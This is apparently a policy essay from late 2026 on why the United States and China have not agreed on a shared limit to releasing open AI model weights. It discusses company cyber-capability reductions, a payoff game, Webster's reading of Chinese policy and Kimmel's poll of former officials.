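| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Reduced offensive cyber abilities, then published the weights | Possibly, by retraining the weights |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Launched it without publishing the weights | No, unless the weights leak |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gave access only to selected organisations | No, unless the weights leak |

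On the surface, this resembles the parallel action that Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes. American and Chinese companies have both concluded that they should not give everyone access to the strongest cyber capabilities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where they could do real harm. Anthropic gives much the same reason for restricting Mythos.

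The Chinese companies' motives are less clear than Yao's remark suggests. Ding and Anderson connect the changes to the ban on exporting attack tools that MOFCOM proposed in October. A company that weakens its model's attack skills is less likely to break the future rule. But the proposal can't explain Z.ai's precautions, which came two months earlier. Z.ai may have been preparing for rules that officials had raised in the summer meetings, or it may have thought its model was dangerous.

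Moonshot published K3.1 Pro three weeks after the proposal, which is too little time to retrain a model of that size on data without hacking material. Either it had started earlier, or it suppressed the model's hacking skills late in training, which users could probably reverse more easily. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing hacking material from the training data a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness.

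Alibaba's step is the only one on the Chinese side that resembles a release limit, and it also has the most obvious commercial explanation, since a company that keeps its weights can charge for all access to the model. Alibaba may have wanted the revenue, feared misuse, or preferred to wait until MOFCOM settled its rules. Its later behaviour would depend on the motive. If it wanted revenue, it might publish its next flagship when a rival's open model starts taking its customers, whereas fear of misuse would give it a reason to hold back even then.

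The companies have acted more in parallel than the governments have. Beijing's proposed ban on attack tools puts some pressure on Chinese developers, but Washington has no equivalent rule for open models and encourages American companies to publish more of them. The parallel does not extend to model size, since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro to everyone even though it is as large as K3.

Restraint of this kind can also end without anyone breaking a promise. DeepSeek's models have been popular with hackers, and it is not among the companies that Ding and Anderson say have reduced their models' cyber skills. In October the American security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If DeepSeek publishes a stronger model with its attack skills intact, Moonshot and Tencent will have weakened their own products while criminals choose DeepSeek's.

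The governments could at least test how effective the restraint is. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could both download K3.1 Pro, try to restore its cyber skills through further training, and compare the result with K3. The test would fit within the exchange of methods that Bessent proposed. If a few days of inexpensive training restored the skills, both sides would know that such reductions are no substitute for withholding the weights.

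## Why neither government has adopted a shared limit

Neither government appears to have publicly rejected a shared limit, probably because neither has formally proposed one to the other. Officials have therefore never had to give their reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from speeches, draft rules and participants' accounts of unofficial talks. Several explanations fit that record, but some explain opposition to AI rules in general better than the lack of a limit on open release.

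### Unequal sacrifice

A shared limit would be a bigger concession for the country whose companies publish their best models. A simple game with invented payoffs shows why this matters. The order of the payoffs is based on what each country's developers publish in 2026. In the game, the United States represents a country whose leading developers keep their models closed, and China represents one whose developers publish theirs.

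Suppose that a release of weights above the limit, by either country, does 3 units of harm to both, for example through cyberattacks. A second release does no further harm, because attackers already have what they need. The United States gains only 1 unit from publishing, since its leading companies earn their money from closed models. China gains 4, in users, reputation and influence.

| Who publishes | Result for the United States | Result for China | Result for China if it puts its own harm at 5 |
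|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Only China | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | −2 | 1 | −1 |

With the harm at 3, China does better by publishing, whatever the United States does. If the United States holds back, China gets 1 by publishing and 0 by holding back. If the United States publishes, China gets 1 by publishing and −3 by holding back, because it suffers the damage from the American release anyway. The United States can foresee that China will publish, so it publishes too, getting −2 instead of −3. It would be 2 better off if neither published.

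A deal to withhold weights would leave China 1 point worse off than if both sides published, so China would need compensation worth more than 1. The United States would not pay more than 2, because at that price it would do just as well letting both sides publish. A payment of 1.5 would leave each side half a point better off. The payment would have to come in instalments, since China would do best by taking a single payment and publishing anyway. Instalments would also give China some protection, because Moonshot could still publish the weights it had held back if Washington stopped paying.

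The most obvious thing the United States could offer is better AI chips, a trade that MacCarthy and Schonander oppose. Beijing might not want them much. In November, The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes the caution to Washington's terms. Washington takes a share of the revenue and requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese officials worry about tampering. More advanced chips would tempt Beijing more, but Washington would also be giving up more, and the deal might no longer benefit both sides.

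A shared limit would require China to give up more than the United States, which is a good explanation of why Beijing would refuse one without compensation. This imbalance doesn't explain why Washington has not asked for a limit, since the United States would gain from it.

### Support for open models

Washington's support for open models may be part of the reason. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told a House committee in September that large AI companies must not gain "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit them and stifle their competitors. He wanted more open models instead. The administration had already left open models out of its testing programme in August.

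Congress leans the same way. Garbarino and Moolenaar published the results of their investigation into Chinese models in November. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they want to ban the models from federal systems and start a "national American open-weight initiative". The government would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to the best American models for training. There is demand for open models. In a column on the findings, Uren (2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that 60 percent of American token requests on the platform in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API.

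In the game, a successful initiative could make a deal impossible. If it raised the American gain from publishing from 1 to 2.5, the United States would get −0.5 when both sides published. It would give up at most 0.5 to avoid that, and China would still need more than 1 to agree. But good American open models would also take users from Chinese ones. If that pushed China's gain below 3, China's decision to publish would depend on what the Americans did. The initiative could make a limit harder or easier to agree, depending on whether it mainly created new users or took existing ones from Alibaba and Moonshot.

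Just Security, an online law and policy journal, has published the familiar warning that closing American open models would let Chinese ones dominate. The warning is an argument against a US-only ban, but a much weaker one against a limit that China shares.

Beijing has more reasons to support open models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists among them geopolitical prestige and the chance to undercut the income of American companies. Open models are also part of what China offers developing countries. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them in connection with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July. Beijing has just promised to close the "intelligence gap" for poorer countries, so it would find it awkward to agree with Washington on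 which models those countries may download.

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government backing had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but they saw no guarantee that it would continue. A limit with a high threshold would not affect most of the models that both governments want to promote, so their support for open models is a better argument against a low threshold than against any limit at all.

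### The American lead

American officials often say that rules on AI would make the country lose its lead. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes Bessent calling American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for the same reason. Frudd reports that in November he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

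In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes a visit to Washington where she heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead of China before slowing down. When she asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the problem is psychological as much as technical. China's electricity supply, engineers and popular open models all add to the fear that it is about to win, even though its models have consistently trailed. If every lead seems too small, the United States will never feel far enough ahead to accept limits.

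ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses estimates to test the fear that China would catch up if American developers slowed down. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. Without American models to learn from, they would be 13 to 14 months behind, because the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power. If American developers held new models back for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might barely change. The estimate of how much China gains by copying depends on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments, and could be quite wrong.

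Both articles are about slowing the development or release of American models in general, but a limit on open release would still let OpenAI and Anthropic train and sell closed models. It might even protect their position, since customers could no longer download a Chinese model nearly as good as theirs. Fear of losing the lead is therefore a weak reason for Washington to oppose this limit, unless officials expect it to be the first of many. They may well expect that, given Trump's hostility to international regulation.

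### Suspicion of containment

American talk about the US lead in AI does more harm on the Chinese side. In May Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that there would probably be no discussions if China were leading. He also planned to put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington saw the talks as a way to use its lead to write the rules.

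Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by a participant in Track II meetings, describes this suspicion. Some Chinese observers think the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and uses pressure when its lead is large. Others worry that joint evaluations could become a channel for collecting intelligence on Chinese companies. Deep inspection of a model's weights and code would probably cross a red line, but without it, Beijing and Washington would both find it hard to verify promises. For a release limit, the worry applies mainly to tests before the weights are published.

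Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, points to Amodei's September essay, in which Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of the strongest models but also wanted to block chip sales to China and restrict distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. When Reuters asked about the essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "threat narratives" but took no position on pacing.

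Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the main obstacles to official talks are political, not technical. In September she advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington announced its rule on overseas computing on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Some Chinese objections have little to do with containment. According to Geopolitechs, some analysts fear that a deal between the two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Many doubt that an American promise would survive a change of president or a hostile Congress. Compensation paid in instalments would therefore look less safe than it does in the game, because a later administration could stop paying and keep the tests it had gained access to.

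China's suspicion that a shared limit is meant to contain it has some basis, since a limit on model size would restrict Chinese developers and barely affect American ones. But the charge of containment also gives Beijing a reason to reject a limit that its companies would dislike anyway. MOFCOM's October draft shows that Chinese officials are willing to set numerical thresholds when they control the rules. Xiao, who is not hostile to Beijing's position, says it has yet to publish a clear agenda for the talks, so the United States shapes many of the proposals that Chinese officials then distrust.

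### Past promises and undefined terms

Earlier agreements give both sides reason to doubt a shared limit. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes several in a September 2026 article for ChinaTalk. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last long. In 2022 China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In 2023 the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart about a Chinese spy balloon, but the Chinese army did not put the call through.

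A release limit based on model size would avoid some of these problems, because a company's breach would be easy to see and nobody would have to judge intent. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be more like the 2015 promise, because the two sides could disagree about what counts as dangerous. It would also depend on regular contact between testers, which Beijing or Washington could suspend over Taiwan or another dispute.

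Differences in language make the terms harder to agree on. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protection against foreign threats as much as protection of users. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a badly defined limit could allow the release of an open model that spreads around the world and that people can adapt for cyberattacks or biological design. Officials who had agreed to that limit would have approved the release.

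The vagueness of the published proposals is the weakest explanation for the lack of a shared limit. Governments don't need a finished think-tank text to act. MOFCOM met companies in the early summer and published its own numerical thresholds in October. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a limit, their officials could draft at least a crude one in about the same time. The proposals are more likely to be vague because no government has asked for the details.

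### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel also asked two groups what they thought official dialogue could achieve. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, all of them his professional contacts. The second was six people involved in Track II work or AI safety, whom he found through his contacts and their referrals.

Both groups rated 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety, scoring each from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress, given how often such talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some topics from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues and others from press coverage of the planned talks.

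The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but differed on what was possible. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent feasibility, presumably meaning an average above the middle of the scale:

- nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding
- using new AI models to find and close flaws in open-source software

The second topic concerns ordinary software whose code is public, not the release of open-weight models. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered them more urgent.

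When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI could make worse, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Kimmel recommends a working group that begins with sharing information and moves towards closer cooperation, and considers treaties unlikely in the near term. None of the four topics is a limit on open release, though talks on biosecurity controls or non-state actors could lead to one, since terrorist groups can download open models as easily as anyone else.

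A poll of 13 people is weak evidence. If the seven former officials gave a topic an average of 3.14, changing one rating from 4 to 2 would lower the average to 2.86, below the middle of the scale. If ratings typically differed from the average by about a point, even a random sample of seven would have a margin of error of roughly 0.9 either way, and Kimmel's sample was not random. With 12 topics, chance could easily determine which ones ranked highest.

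The difference between the groups is a little more informative, because it ran the same way on almost every topic. But people who take part in Track II talks probably believe in dialogue more than most, and six of them cannot represent the rest. The former officials were all American, so their scores are not direct evidence of what Chinese negotiators consider feasible. Kimmel's ranking fits the understanding the leaders later reached in Shenzhen on human control of military decisions, the subject closest to the nuclear one, but a single match could be a coincidence.

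### Webster's reading of Chinese policy

American commentators have expected China to close its open models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not decided whether to do so. He starts from Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July. Many people noticed that Xi wanted to "encourage open source and openness", but fewer noticed his next point, which was about risk awareness and control.

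Webster sees China's attempt to pursue both development and security as an old pattern. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI tell the state to give both equal emphasis. Officials know that the two can conflict but insist on having both. They could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, so they evidently did not think the risk was unacceptable.

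He considers what might change their minds:

- **Political dissent.** Webster thinks this is an unlikely trigger. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they post, so opponents of the Communist Party would find it hard to reach many people even with a powerful model.
- **Cyberattacks.** These could tip the balance, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model for a catastrophe, as some people blamed China for Covid. But Chinese systems are already vulnerable, and an attacker needs skill, money and a motive as well as a model.
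- **Biological or chemical weapons.** A convincing demonstration in a laboratory could alarm the leadership. Officials might still respond by making developers remove dangerous training data, without banning open release.
- **Trouble in America first.** Because Chinese models trail by some months, officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers before Chinese ones do, which would leave Beijing time to block a release.

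The expectation of a warning is perhaps the most important reason to wait on a shared limit, because a government that expects one has little reason to accept a permanent restriction now. The warning may not be much use, however, because the gap is only months long and a model that is already public when the trouble appears will stay public.

A July article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, predicted more confidently that Chinese regulators would act. It argued that hackers would probably use capable open models in ways that embarrassed the Party, and that Washington had a chance to influence the resulting rules. MOFCOM's October draft fits Webster's account better. The ministry justified its controls partly by the danger of misuse but promised automatic licences for open releases, which gave Beijing a way to intervene without using it.

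Webster also has doubts about asking why China has not restricted open models, since the question assumes that it should have. Outsiders may assume this because they expect China's leaders to think like cautious AI safety researchers. The same is true of asking why there is no shared limit. Rival governments do not make most of the agreements they could, and the lack of this one would need less explaining if fewer people saw it as the sensible course.

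### What could change the outcome

In the game, Webster's cyber and biological triggers correspond to an increase in the harm China expects to itself. If China put that harm at 5 instead of 3, it would lose 1 by publishing and would prefer to hold back as long as the United States did too. Mutual restraint would then be stable without compensation.

Mutual release would also remain stable. If China expected the United States to release, it would suffer the harm of 5 anyway, so it would do better to release too and gain 4. China would hold back only if it thought the chance of American restraint was above 80 percent (its gain of 4 divided by its harm of 5). The United States would need a chance of only about 33 percent (1 divided by 3).

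At this point assurance would matter more than payment. Advance notice of releases, shared test results and a quick response to leaks could all raise each side's confidence, while American calls for more open models would lower China's confidence. Developers outside the two countries matter too, because a release by Mistral would do the same damage as one by OpenAI. The 80 percent would therefore have to be China's confidence that no developer outside China would publish its weights.

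A serious attack that used an open model against Chinese hospitals or banks could bring about this change. If a similar attack hit American targets and raised only the American harm to 5, the United States would be willing to pay up to 4 for a deal, but China would still publish unless it was paid. Washington might prefer to threaten a penalty, since a penalty greater than 1 would also make publishing unattractive to China. The game leaves out China's retaliation, which could easily leave the United States worse off than paying would.

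Change could also come without an incident if publishing became less profitable. Webster thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in 2026. Alibaba released open weights again with Qwen 3.8, then kept its latest flagship closed. Zhao points out that Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed companies and that Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing, so investors will want revenue. If China's gain fell from 4 to 2 while its harm stayed at 3, mutual restraint would be stable, though China would need to be about 67 percent confident that the US would also hold back.

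American restrictions on renting chips abroad could delay Moonshot's next Kimi model, but they may also make the company more eager to publish the weights, because it would be less able to serve customers itself.

The game simplifies most of this. It treats the harm as known, although officials in the two countries could honestly disagree about whether it is 1 or 10. It assumes a single decision, but companies release new models every few months and each side can respond to what the other did. It predicts that the United States will publish its strongest models in reply to China's. Bessent would like more American open models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their best models closed.

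That last failure comes from treating each country as a single actor. Nvidia and Microsoft want open models, Anthropic wants tests before release, and Bessent has acknowledged that his department and Lutnick's differ over chips, though he now plays this down. In China, MOFCOM handles exports and the internet regulator handles content, and Alibaba can earn money from its cloud business in ways that a start-up like Moonshot cannot. Developers get most of the gain from publishing weights, while hospitals, banks and others who had no say bear the harm. A government might decide that a limit was good for the country and still fail to adopt it, because the companies that would lose from it are better organised than the people it would protect.
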